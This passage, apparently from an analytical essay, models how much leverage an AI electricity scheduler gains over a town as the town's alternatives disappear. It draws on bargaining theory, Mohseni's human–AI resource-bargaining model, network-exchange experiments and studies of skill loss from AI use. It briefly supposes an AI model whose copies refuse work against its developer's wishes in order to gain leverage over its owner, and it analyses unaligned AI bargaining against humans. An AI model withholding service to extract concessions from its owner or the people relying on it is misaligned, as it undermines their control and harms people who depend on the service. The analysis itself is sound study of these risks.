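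Those experiments mostly concern binding agreements. A town may have no practical way to enforce a promise made by whoever controls its only scheduler, so informal agreements matter too. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) models people who are honest but for whom it takes effort to resist the temptation to break their word. It adapts both rules to this setting, calling the Nash approach "split-the-difference" and the outside-option principle "deal-me-out". A version of deal-me-out that allowed for temptation predicted behaviour best.

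Neither rule predicts exact amounts reliably. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the players' outside options, the cost of delay, the chance of a forced end to the talks and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Behaviour still changed in the predicted direction, by 48% to 88% of the predicted amount by Anbarci and Feltovich's calculation, depending on the outcome considered.

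Anbarci and Feltovich looked more closely at disagreement payoffs by having pairs of students at the University of Aberdeen bargain over £10. Each student first earned a disagreement payoff of 15p for every string of letters they correctly converted into numbers. In some pairs, both students made a single demand at the same time, while other pairs had two minutes to exchange offers. A pair that failed to agree received its disagreement payoffs, so the relevant prediction is the Nash split, under which each extra pound in a player's own disagreement payoff should raise that player's share by 50p and each extra pound in the opponent's should lower it by 50p.

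Players responded less than predicted, especially when an equal split was still acceptable to both. For pairs that agreed, the table gives the actual response as a percentage of the predicted one.

| Form of bargaining | Neither disagreement payoff above half the total | One disagreement payoff above half the total |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 25% | 72% |
| Two minutes of offers | 68% | 87% |

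The 87% is statistically compatible with a full response. Equal splits account for much of the difference between the columns. In the two-minute version, 42% of agreements were equal splits when neither player's disagreement payoff was more than half the total. When one player's was, only 8% were equal splits, because an equal split would have paid that player less than disagreeing.

If the town and the AI's controller bargained like these students, the AI would get about 40 when the backup centre was the town's best alternative, between the Nash split's 35 and the outside-option principle's 50. It would get 50 once the centre closed. The third loss would therefore still leave the town about 10 per period worse off, compared with 15 under the Nash split. This is a rough guide at best, since a company that controls an essential service may bargain harder than students dividing £10. The experiments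 give good reason to expect worse terms after losing a strong alternative, but they are weaker support for any particular figure for the AI's share. Leverage doesn't depend on that figure, so it is the better quantity to follow from case to case.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni applies an unequal Nash split to humans and AI on a much larger scale. The two parties divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. The payoffs to humans and to the AI are

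u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

u_A(x) = (1 − α)G(x) + αu_H(x)

Here s is the productivity of resources in human hands, and α is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to the human payoff. The threshold x̄ is the share of resources that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. G(x), the AI's output towards its own goal, is κ(1 − x) if humans get at least x̄ and θκ(1 − x) if they get less. The AI's capability, κ, is its output per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, runs from 0, when it can produce nothing without human support, to 1, when it doesn't need any.

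If bargaining fails, humans get

d_H = (1 − δ)b_H

Here b_H is the human payoff before AI, and δ is the fraction of it that humans would lose, which Mohseni calls the cost of conflict for humans. In most of the paper, the AI's disagreement payoff, d_A, is what the AI would get with all the resources and no human contribution. The agreed share maximises (u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p, where p is again the AI's bargaining power.

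By Mohseni's Theorem 4, wherever an agreement exists, raising any one of δ, θ and p while the other parameters stay fixed never raises the agreed human share. The electricity example shows why. One deal gives the town 80 and the AI 20, and another gives them 70 and 30. When the town's alternative is worth 60, the products of the gains are 20 × 20 = 400 and 10 × 30 = 300, so the first deal wins. When the alternative is worth 30, the products are 50 × 20 = 1,000 and 40 × 30 = 1,200, so the second wins. Moving from the second deal to the first doubles the town's gain in the first case but adds only a quarter to it in the second, while the AI gives up the same 10 in both.

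Each of the three losses in the electricity example increases δ. Let b_H be 90, which is what the town could get without this AI before losing any alternatives. Then δ is 0 at the start, ⅓ when the dispatchers are the best alternative, ⅔ when the backup centre is, and 1 when nothing is left. The AI's capability κ and independence θ stay fixed, because the AI can do the same things and needs the same things from people as before. This calculation counts the rival as one of the town's alternatives, which departs from Mohseni, who treats all AI systems as a single party and would therefore put the rival on the AI's side of the negotiation.

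The same four values of δ make a large difference in Mohseni's own formulas. Suppose the AI gives no weight to the human payoff, bargaining power is equal, s is 3, θ is 0.1 and x̄ is 0.05. The agreed human share then falls from 0.57 to 0.46, 0.39 and 0.33. With these values, humans need a third of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, so the last share leaves them slightly worse off. The shares are the same for any κ because, when α is 0, capability multiplies both what the AI would get from a deal and what it would get alone, and so cancels out.

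Mohseni instead illustrates the results with a path along which capability grows a thousandfold while θ rises from 0.1 to 1, δ from 0.2 to 0.95 and p from 0.15 to 1. If the AI gives no weight to the human payoff, humans fall below their pre-AI position a little more than a quarter of the way along. Because all four quantities increase together, the path can't show how much of that fall is due to δ. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that δ, θ and p increase with capability.

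Mohseni also calculated, for 16,384 combinations of parameters, how much alignment humans would need to stay above their pre-AI position. When the AI's goals scale with its capability, the required alignment had a rank correlation of 0.15 with δ, compared with 0.40 for θ and 0.32 for p. These correlations depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, but they suggest that the electricity example, in which only δ changes, makes δ look more important than it is in the full model.

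### When leverage can be used

Leverage of 100 produces a concession only if someone wants one. In Mohseni's model, an AI with α = 1 cares only about the human payoff, so it would leave all the resources to humans, however badly they would do without the AI. If the scheduler is only a tool, the use of its leverage depends on what its controller wants.

The AI's side must also be able to withhold the service and have a reason to do it. If the town has a copy of the software and can run it on its own machines, the controller has nothing to withhold. Even if the controller can withhold the service, it may lose by doing so. Suppose it earns 5 per period from the town and threatens to leave unless it gets 40. If the council refuses, the controller gets 0 by leaving and 5 by staying, so a council that understands this can refuse and expect it to stay. The threat is more believable if the controller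 could earn as much by using the same computers elsewhere, or if other towns are watching and will pay more after seeing one town cut off. A threat of a brief interruption may also be credible when a threat of a permanent one is not.

What each side knows about the other also matters. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers parties who cannot verify each other's outside options. When they are dividing a fixed sum of money, any procedure that always reaches an efficient deal must give each party an expected payoff independent of its own outside option. Otherwise, a party could gain by claiming its option had improved, and the other would have no reason to believe the claim. If only the town knows how good its dispatchers still are, the AI's leverage rises as their skill declines, but its share may not rise until the controller finds out.

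Finally, the AI's side may need the town. So far its disagreement payoff has been 0, but suppose that it would lose k per period without a deal, perhaps because the town supplies its data centre with cheap power. The AI's gain from a deal is then x + k, and the equal Nash split gives it

x = (100 − a − k)/2

The AI's leverage over the town is still 100 − a, and k is the town's leverage over the AI. In Emerson's terms, the difference is the AI's power advantage, and the AI's share is half of it. If the town has no alternative and k is 100, the AI's share is 0, although each side could do the other great harm by leaving. If k is larger than the AI's leverage, the AI's side makes concessions to the town.

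Mohseni's model has two corresponding sources of human leverage, the AI's dependence on what humans supply (1 − θ) and the losses humans could impose on it if bargaining failed. Neither necessarily helps a particular town. Mohseni proves that if the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. A company that schedules electricity for 500 similar towns depends heavily on towns in general, but it would lose only about a five-hundredth of its income if any one of them left. That town would lose the whole 100 if it had no other scheduler.

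## First case: a competing supplier leaves

Suppose the company behind the rival AI closes its electricity business, for reasons unrelated to the town or its present scheduler. The town's own dispatchers are now its best alternative, so the value of that alternative falls from 90 to 60 and the AI's leverage rises from 10 to 40. Before the closure, the town would have refused a demand that left it 25 worse off per period, but now it does better to give in.

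The four-state model doesn't include the rival, so the AI has the same actions and outcomes after the rival leaves. Its empowerment is still 2 bits, its POWER is still 4/5, and running plan A still has an AUP penalty of 1.8 and a relative reachability penalty of 0. This would be different if the AI had caused the exit, because driving out a competitor would then be one of the outcomes it can bring about.

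### Counting the rival as a party

The Nash split treats the negotiation as between two parties, and the rival affects it only through the number 90. The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, counts the rival as a party too. It gives each party the average amount that its joining adds to what the partnership can produce, taken over all the possible orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

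The dispatchers work for the town, so the town can produce 60 by itself. It can produce 90 with the rival and 100 with the AI. All three together also produce 100, because the town needs only one scheduler. Without the town, the two suppliers have nothing to schedule and produce 0.

| Order of joining | Added by the AI | Added by the rival | Added by the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, AI, rival | 40 | 0 | 60 |
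| Town, rival, AI | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| AI, town, rival | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AI, rival, town | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rival, town, AI | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rival, AI, town | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 10 | 5 | 85 |

After the rival leaves, the town and the AI can join in only two orders. The AI adds 40 if it joins second and nothing if it joins first, so its Shapley value is the average, 20, and the town's is 80.

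The AI's Shapley value doubles, from 10 to 20, while its share under the equal Nash split quadruples, from 5 to 20. The two methods give the same result after the exit, as they always do with only two parties. They differ before the exit because, in the order shown in the table's first row, the AI arrives before the rival and gets credit for all the value it adds over the dispatchers. The Nash split never gives the AI that credit while the rival is on the market, because it compares the AI only with the town's best alternative.

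The Shapley value is odd as a forecast because it gives the rival 5 for doing no work. It's hard to see who would pay the rival this amount, even for keeping the AI's price down. The town and the AI receive 95 between them but could produce 100 without the rival, so they would do better to leave it out and share the other 5. Economists say that a division is in the *core* if no group of parties could do better on its own. In the core, the rival gets nothing, and the AI gets at most 10 before the exit and at most 40 after it, which are the same amounts as its leverage.

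How much the town loses from the exit depends heavily on the method. Its share falls by 5 under the Shapley value, 15 under the equal Nash split and 30 under the outside-option principle. The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a party. If the dispatchers bargained separately through a union, the town alone would have only the backup centre's 30, and the AI's Shapley value after the exit would be 25 instead of 20.

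### If the rival can return

A supplier that has left a market may come back when prices rise. Suppose the rival could resume its service six periods after the town asked it to. If the town refuses a demand and the AI withdraws for good, the dispatchers take over for six periods, and the town loses 40 in each, or 240 in total. The rival then returns, and the loss falls to 10 per period. Had the rival never left, the town would have lost only 60 over the first six periods. Its absence therefore adds 180 to the town's loss from refusing, all of it in those six periods.

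The possibility of return does little against a short demand. For any concession that lasts six periods or fewer, the town would still give up as much as 40 per period. A longer contract is different, because the town would be making concessions in periods when it could have had the rival. If the contract runs for n periods, where n is at least 6, and the town values all periods equally, the largest concession it would accept is

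(240 + 10(n − 6)) / n = 10 + 180/n per period

This comes to 40 for a six-period contract, 19 for twenty periods and 13 for sixty. A town that expects competition to return should therefore be wary of signing a long contract on the terms it would accept for a short one.

If, on the day the rival leaves, the town asks it to return, the extra cost of refusing the AI's demand falls by 30 each period and reaches zero after six. The AI's controller therefore does best to make its demand early, before the town has a replacement on the way.

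This assumes that the rival would return, and it may have good reason not to. Coming back costs money. If the AI's controller lowers its price as soon as the rival reappears, the town will probably stay with the AI, and the rival will have spent the money for nothing. A rival that foresees this will want a contract or a fee before it starts. Under the equal Nash split, the town gets 95 with the rival on the market and 80 without, so it would gain from paying a standby supplier anything up to 15 per period, even if it never used that supplier. But if several towns buy from the same AI, each would prefer that another town paid the fee, and perhaps none will.

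A model that the town has downloaded is a more dependable fallback, because its developer can't take the copy back by leaving the market. If such a model were worth 80 to the town after the cost of machines and staff, the rival's exit would raise the AI's leverage to 20 instead of 40. The town gets this protection in full only if the model is ready to run. If installing it takes two periods, the town would lose 40 in each of those periods and 20 in each period after that.

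### Experiments in which people lose a partner

The calculations predict that a supplier gets better terms when its customer loses an alternative. Sociologists and economists have tested such predictions for almost fifty years by having people bargain in small networks where each person can deal only with certain others. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel review this work in *Social Exchange Networks* and trace the standard design to a 1983 experiment by Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and two colleagues. Each participant gets a random position in the network and keeps it throughout. Connected pairs trade offers on how to split a fixed sum, and they earn nothing if time runs out before they agree. In most of these experiments a person can make only one deal per round, much as the town needs only one scheduler. The 1983 experiment had five positions and told participants little about each other's profits,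 so that a wish for equal earnings would affect the bargaining less.

An earlier experiment is closer to the town's situation, since the town still has an alternative after the rival leaves, but a worse one. Cook and Emerson (1978) gave everyone the same number of partners and varied the value of the deals. In the balanced version all deals had the same value, and in the unbalanced version a deal with the person at the centre was worth more than a deal between two others. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, the gap in earnings between the centre and the rest became very small in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. *The value of exchange*, a later laboratory study, found that the value of a person's alternatives affected their use of power about as strongly as the availability of alternatives did.

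Cook and Emerson also found that a strong position showed in people's behaviour even when they did not know they held it. The AI's controller might therefore get better terms without learning that the rival had left, and notice only that the town had stopped refusing things.

In 1988, Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed measuring power directly from the shape of a network. Their index, described in Centrality Zoo's *graph theoretic power index gpi*, counts the separate paths that lead away from a position. Paths with an odd number of links add to the index and paths with an even number subtract from it, because a direct partner is an advantage but a partner's other partner is a competitor.

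If the AI and the rival were the town's only possible schedulers, the town would have two paths of length one and a score of 2. The AI would have one path to the town and one through it to the rival, for a score of 0. If the rival then left, both would score 1 and the town's advantage would disappear. But with the dispatchers and the backup centre included, the town's score only falls from 4 to 3 and the AI's stays at 0, because the paths from the AI to its competitors all run through the town and count as one. The index is a poor guide when partners differ this much in value, because it only counts them. It would give the same result if the backup centre had closed instead of the rival, although that would have left the AI's leverage at 10.

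The simplest unequal network is a line of three people. The person in the middle can deal with either of the others, who can deal only with the middle person. If all deals are worth the same, the two at the ends should undercut each other until the person in the middle gets nearly everything. Borch and Girard's *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks* cites earlier research in which the person in the middle got about 23 points out of 24.

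Their own experiment closely resembles a rival's exit. Five people stood in a line, and each could make one deal worth 24 points. The second person could deal with the first or the third. Sometimes the third dealt with the fourth, which left the first and second with only each other. The table shows average earnings in the second and fourth positions over the last ten rounds.

| Situation when the deal was made | Points out of 24 | Share of the total |
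|---|---|---|
| All five people still available | 17.5 | 73% |
| Three left in a line, with this person in the middle | 18.8 | 78% |
| Two left, with only each other to deal with | 13.9 | 58% |

Losing the alternative reduced these people's earnings by 3.6 points, a statistically significant drop. The person at the end of the line went from 6.5 points to 10.1, despite having gained no new partner and having nothing more to offer. That is about two-thirds of the way to the equal split of 12 that theory predicts for an isolated pair. The comparison is imperfect because pairs still bargaining after others have settled may be unusually stubborn. The person in the middle of the three-person line also earned well below 23 points.

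In *Bargaining and Network Structure*, Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005) changed the network in the middle of the experiment. They recruited 105 people in Barcelona, who bargained in groups of seven, usually for ten periods. Each pair could divide 2,500 units of experimental money. The sum fell by 100 after every round without agreement, and anyone who ended a period without a deal received 200. At first, each group formed two separate markets, one with one buyer and two sellers and the other with two buyers and two sellers.

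In theory, the lone buyer earns 2,300 and each seller earns 200. In deals made in the first round of bargaining, the buyer averaged 1,646. The average was between about 1,400 and 1,570 in the first four periods, depending on the version of the experiment. It then rose to more than 1,900 in the versions where the experimenters added a link that should not have affected the buyer. People seem to have needed time to discover how strong the position was, or to become willing to use it.

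In the other versions, the new link let one of the two competing sellers also sell to a buyer in the four-person market. This joined all seven people in a single market with four sellers and three buyers, so one seller was bound to be left out. The two sellers in the former four-person market had no part in the new link, but their averages fell from between 1,119 and 1,262 to between 729 and 934, still far more than the predicted 200.

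This suggests that a rival's exit could worsen the terms in a town that had never bought from it. Suppose a neighbouring town uses a third supplier, which keeps its price low for fear of losing customers to the first town's suppliers. When one of those suppliers leaves, the third has less reason to keep its price low. But the experiment added a link, whereas an exit removes some, and people may not give up good terms as readily as they accept them. Charness and colleagues found some evidence of this. The more that people in a given position had earned in earlier periods, the less likely the next person in that position was to accept any particular offer. A town that has paid 5 for years may refuse to pay 20, at least for a while.

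But they also found that people with only one possible partner did worse than people with two, even where theory predicted the same amount for both. In one version, two sellers were each predicted to earn 1,300 before the new link appeared. The seller with two possible buyers averaged 1,333, and the seller with one averaged 1,082. Charness and colleagues suggest that having only one connection makes people nervous. A council with only one scheduler left to deal with may therefore concede more than its alternatives require.

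*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) used much larger networks, in which 36 people had one minute to make deals worth $2 each. Having more possible partners tended to help. In theory, someone with two partners who have nobody else should take practically the whole $2, but such lopsided deals were rare, and more than a third of all deals were equal splits. People also left money unclaimed, mostly because pairs could not agree on a division.

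People may stop short of the extremes for several reasons. Cook and Emerson found that concern for fairness and commitments to particular partners restrained people's use of power. Experiments may also be too short, since the lone buyer's earnings were still rising when Charness and colleagues stopped. A company negotiating with a town has more time than a student in a laboratory and probably less concern for fairness, so its results may be closer to the theory. I would not rely too heavily on this, because companies also care about their reputations and about regulators.

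The experiments also support the direction of the effect Emerson's theory predicts more strongly than they support any exact formula. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 2008 comparison of ten theories of exchange networks, in which the numerical version of Emerson's theory ranked ninth. The top-ranked theory combined Markovsky's index with a measure of how strongly each side resists a poor offer.

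### Whose leverage it is

In 1984 Cook and Mary Gillmore let the two weaker people in a three-person network join forces against the stronger one. The weaker two often did, and their coalition then split the profits almost equally with the stronger person. The town's suppliers could do something similar while both are still in business. If the AI's owner bought the rival, the town could no longer bargain with one supplier by threatening to switch to the other, and its best alternative to dealing with that owner would be the dispatchers.

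The purchase gives the AI's owner more leverage than the AI itself has. The rival system would still be worth 90, so the town would give up only 10 per period to keep this AI. But it would give up 40 to keep its relationship with the company, which now controls both systems. An audit of the AI alone would miss three-quarters of the company's leverage.

The model can also have more leverage than the companies that offer it. Suppose that several companies offer the same AI model at the same price, and that the rival model has left the market. Each company has leverage of 0, because the town can get an identical service from another. The model has leverage of 40, but only someone who can stop all the companies from offering it can use that leverage. This might be the developer, if its licence allows it to withdraw permission, or the model itself, if every copy refused the same work.

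One can tell who has the leverage in a real dispute by asking who can withhold the service and who would receive the concession. In the 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the company set the conditions and negotiated, so any leverage that came from the department's need for Claude was Anthropic's. The case would be different if Claude had refused the work against Anthropic's wishes.

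An AI that could do that would also have leverage over its owner. Under the equal Nash split, the electricity AI's owner receives 5 per period from the town while the rival is available and 20 after it leaves. If the owner had no other model to replace the AI, it would give up to 5 per period to keep the AI working before the rival leaves, and up to 20 afterwards. An owner with an equally good replacement would give up nothing in either case and would keep all the leverage over the town.

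## Second case: human skills decline from disuse

Once the rival has left, the town's best alternative is its own dispatchers. So far their value has stayed at 60, as if they practised regularly, but the AI now does all the scheduling. Suppose they stop practising on the day the rival leaves and lose 5% of their remaining skill each period. After t periods they are worth 60 × 0.95ᵗ to the town. Their value halves to 30 after ln ½ / ln 0.95, or about 13.5, periods. In that time the AI's leverage rises from 40 to 70.

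Leverage then stops rising, because the backup centre still offers 30 and the town would now turn to it first. The dispatchers keep getting worse and are worth about 13 after 30 periods, but the town's bargaining position is the same as in period 14.

| Periods without practice | Dispatchers' value | Leverage while the rival is present | Leverage with the rival gone | Leverage with the rival and backup centre gone |
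|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 46 | 10 | 54 | 54 |
| 10 | 36 | 10 | 64 | 64 |
| 14 | 29 | 10 | 70 | 71 |
| 30 | 13 | 10 | 70 | 87 |

The AI has the same four actions and outcomes throughout, so none of its option-based measures changes. A model that recorded the dispatchers' skill might give different values for the two penalties, because the AI's own service leaves the dispatchers idle.

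### When the skill fades before the rival leaves

Suppose the dispatchers stop practising while the rival is still in business. They lose skill at the same rate, but the town would go to the rival if the AI stopped, so leverage stays at 10. If the rival leaves in period 14 or later, leverage jumps from 10 to 70 in a day.

Leverage ends at 70 in either order, but how much each loss seems to add depends on which comes first. If the rival leaves first, its exit adds 30 and the loss of skill adds another 30. If the skill goes first, that adds nothing, and the rival's exit then adds 60. In that second case, a council that tracked only leverage would blame the whole increase on the rival's exit, although half of it would not have happened if the dispatchers had stayed in practice.

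Current leverage depends only on the best remaining alternative. The weaker alternatives determine how much leverage will rise if the best one is lost. The last column of the table shows this for the backup centre, whose closure would add about 1 to leverage in period 14 and 17 in period 30. The whole difference comes from a decline in the weaker alternatives that had no effect on leverage while it was happening.

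This makes practice hard to justify in a budget. Suppose the dispatchers keep their full skill if they run the system for one period in ten. Each of those periods costs the town 40, because it gets a service worth 60 instead of 100 and still pays the AI's fee, so practice costs an average of 4 per period. Under the equal Nash split, the town gets 80 when fully skilled dispatchers are its best alternative and 65 when the backup centre is. Practice therefore gains the town 15 per period after the rival has gone and nothing before. It pays for itself only if the town expects to be without the rival more than about 27% of the time. A good simulator would lower that threshold by reducing the cost of practice.

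### Evidence that people lose skills they have

The 5% rate is an assumption, and researchers still disagree about whether working with AI erodes established skills at all. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

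Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at the records of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. At 5% per period, the dispatchers would lose the same proportion of their skill in between four and five periods.

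The detection rate fell after the AI arrived, but the study can't show that the AI caused this, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. However, the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and the association with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

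Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. They also noted that aviation researchers had studied the problem earlier, and cited Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

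Two other colonoscopy studies found no loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 matched examinations by 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This study is the closer test of the Polish result because, like the Polish study, it measured unaided work while AI was in regular use. It was not randomised either, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

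In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 Norwegian doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
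| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval allows for a modest loss, but not one as large as the central Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the two studies counted different things and their intervals overlap. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people go back to working unaided.

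Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another reading in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. Doctors with a reliable detection tool may practise detection less and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve what doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The dispatchers might similarly become better at planning repairs. That would benefit the town, but it would lower the AI's leverage only if it made the dispatchers better able to cope when the AI stopped.

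Skill loss can also go unnoticed for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a group of accountants whose employer withdrew an automated system. The software was not AI, and the accountants had used it for more than a decade, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). After losing it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A later case study by much the same team, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), concludes that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the automation is running. Case studies like these can't show how common the problem is, but they fit the dispatchers' situation better than the colonoscopy studies do, because the doctors in those studies never stopped doing the work themselves.

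If nobody notices the decline, the town may refuse a demand it should have accepted. Suppose the council believes the dispatchers are still worth 60 when they are worth 13, and the AI's controller demands a concession of 50. The council refuses because it thinks it can get 60 from the dispatchers, while giving in would leave it with 50. The AI withdraws, and the town ends up with the backup centre's 30. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off. These steps would have warned the council, but it would also have had a reason to keep the results from the AI's controller.

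Using AI can also improve skills people already have. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites research in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not.

The randomised evidence closest to showing a loss of existing skill covers only minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group solved 74%. That gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems,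 and the AI helped weak participants pass. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group.

A second experiment, with 585 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant, at 71% against 77%. Because assignment was random, access to the AI caused the difference, but it didn't necessarily make anyone forget how to do fractions. The control group had been practising while the others had the AI, and people who have just had instant answers may try less hard.

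### Skills that people never acquire

A dispatcher who joins after the AI has taken over has no scheduling skill to lose. Suppose 5% of the skilled dispatchers retire each period and their replacements never learn to schedule. The team's value then follows the same curve, 60 × 0.95ᵗ, although nobody has forgotten anything. Leverage rises just as fast, but refresher training won't help the replacements because they were never trained.

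The evidence on cause is better here, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn something new with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. This group averaged 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks either. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned by running into errors and fixing them alone.

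Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four programmers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish learning less from forgetting more. Its 55 students wrote short programs using either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs, 89% against 69%, but remembered less about them immediately afterwards, 41% against 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap was there from the start, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot. Some questions were about details of the students' own programs, so the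 scores partly measure memory of that session.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect in a larger randomised experiment. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher on another test a week later. They spent about the same time as the others, but more of it on reading and searching and less on writing. Most used the AI to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better.

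These experiments show that access to AI can reduce or increase what people learn in a single session. The average effects differ, but Shen and Tamkin found weaker results among people who had the AI do the work for them, and so did Contractor and Reyes. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern. Participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Idle dispatchers are closer to the people who asked for answers. They may be worse off than anyone in these experiments, because even a programmer who pastes in the AI's code has to read the task. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from AI agents that need less input than the chat assistant they tested.

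In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when access cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. A supplier that made its system cheaper and easier to use might therefore unintentionally speed up its customers' loss of skill.

Evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests that forbid AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such contests screens out people who have let AI replace their practice. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*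 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why stronger evidence is scarce. The records AI companies collect cover millions of interactions but don't include what people learned, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

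### Relearning time

So far the dispatchers' value has been what they could provide on the day the AI stopped. If they went back to work, they would improve. Suppose their value has fallen to 30, the AI withdraws for good, and each period of practice restores 5 until they are back at 60. The town then loses 70 in the first period, 65 in the second and so on down to 45 in the sixth, or 345 in total, and 40 in each period after that. Dispatchers who had kept their skill would have limited the loss over the first six periods to 240, so letting it fade adds 105 to the cost of refusing a demand. Over a contract of n periods, where n is at least 6, the most the town would concede is

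(345 + 40(n − 6)) / n = 40 + 105/n per period

The same method works for deeper losses if the backup centre can do the scheduling while the dispatchers retrain. After about 35 periods without practice, the dispatchers are worth only 10 and need ten periods to recover. People who never learned the job would probably take longer, so the last row of the table assumes they start from 0 and gain 2 per period.

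| State of the dispatchers when the AI withdraws | Periods to reach 60 | Added cost of refusing | Leverage over one period | Leverage over a 60-period contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully in practice | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Value down to 30 | 6 | 105 | 70 | 42 |
| Value down to 10 | 10 | 225 | 70 | 44 |
| Never trained | 30 | 690 | 70 | 52 |

The decline in the dispatchers' worth below 30 therefore matters even before the backup centre closes. Leverage over a single period stays at 70, but the town needs longer to escape its dependence on the AI and will concede more over a long contract. Recovery time also differs between skill that was lost and skill that was never acquired.

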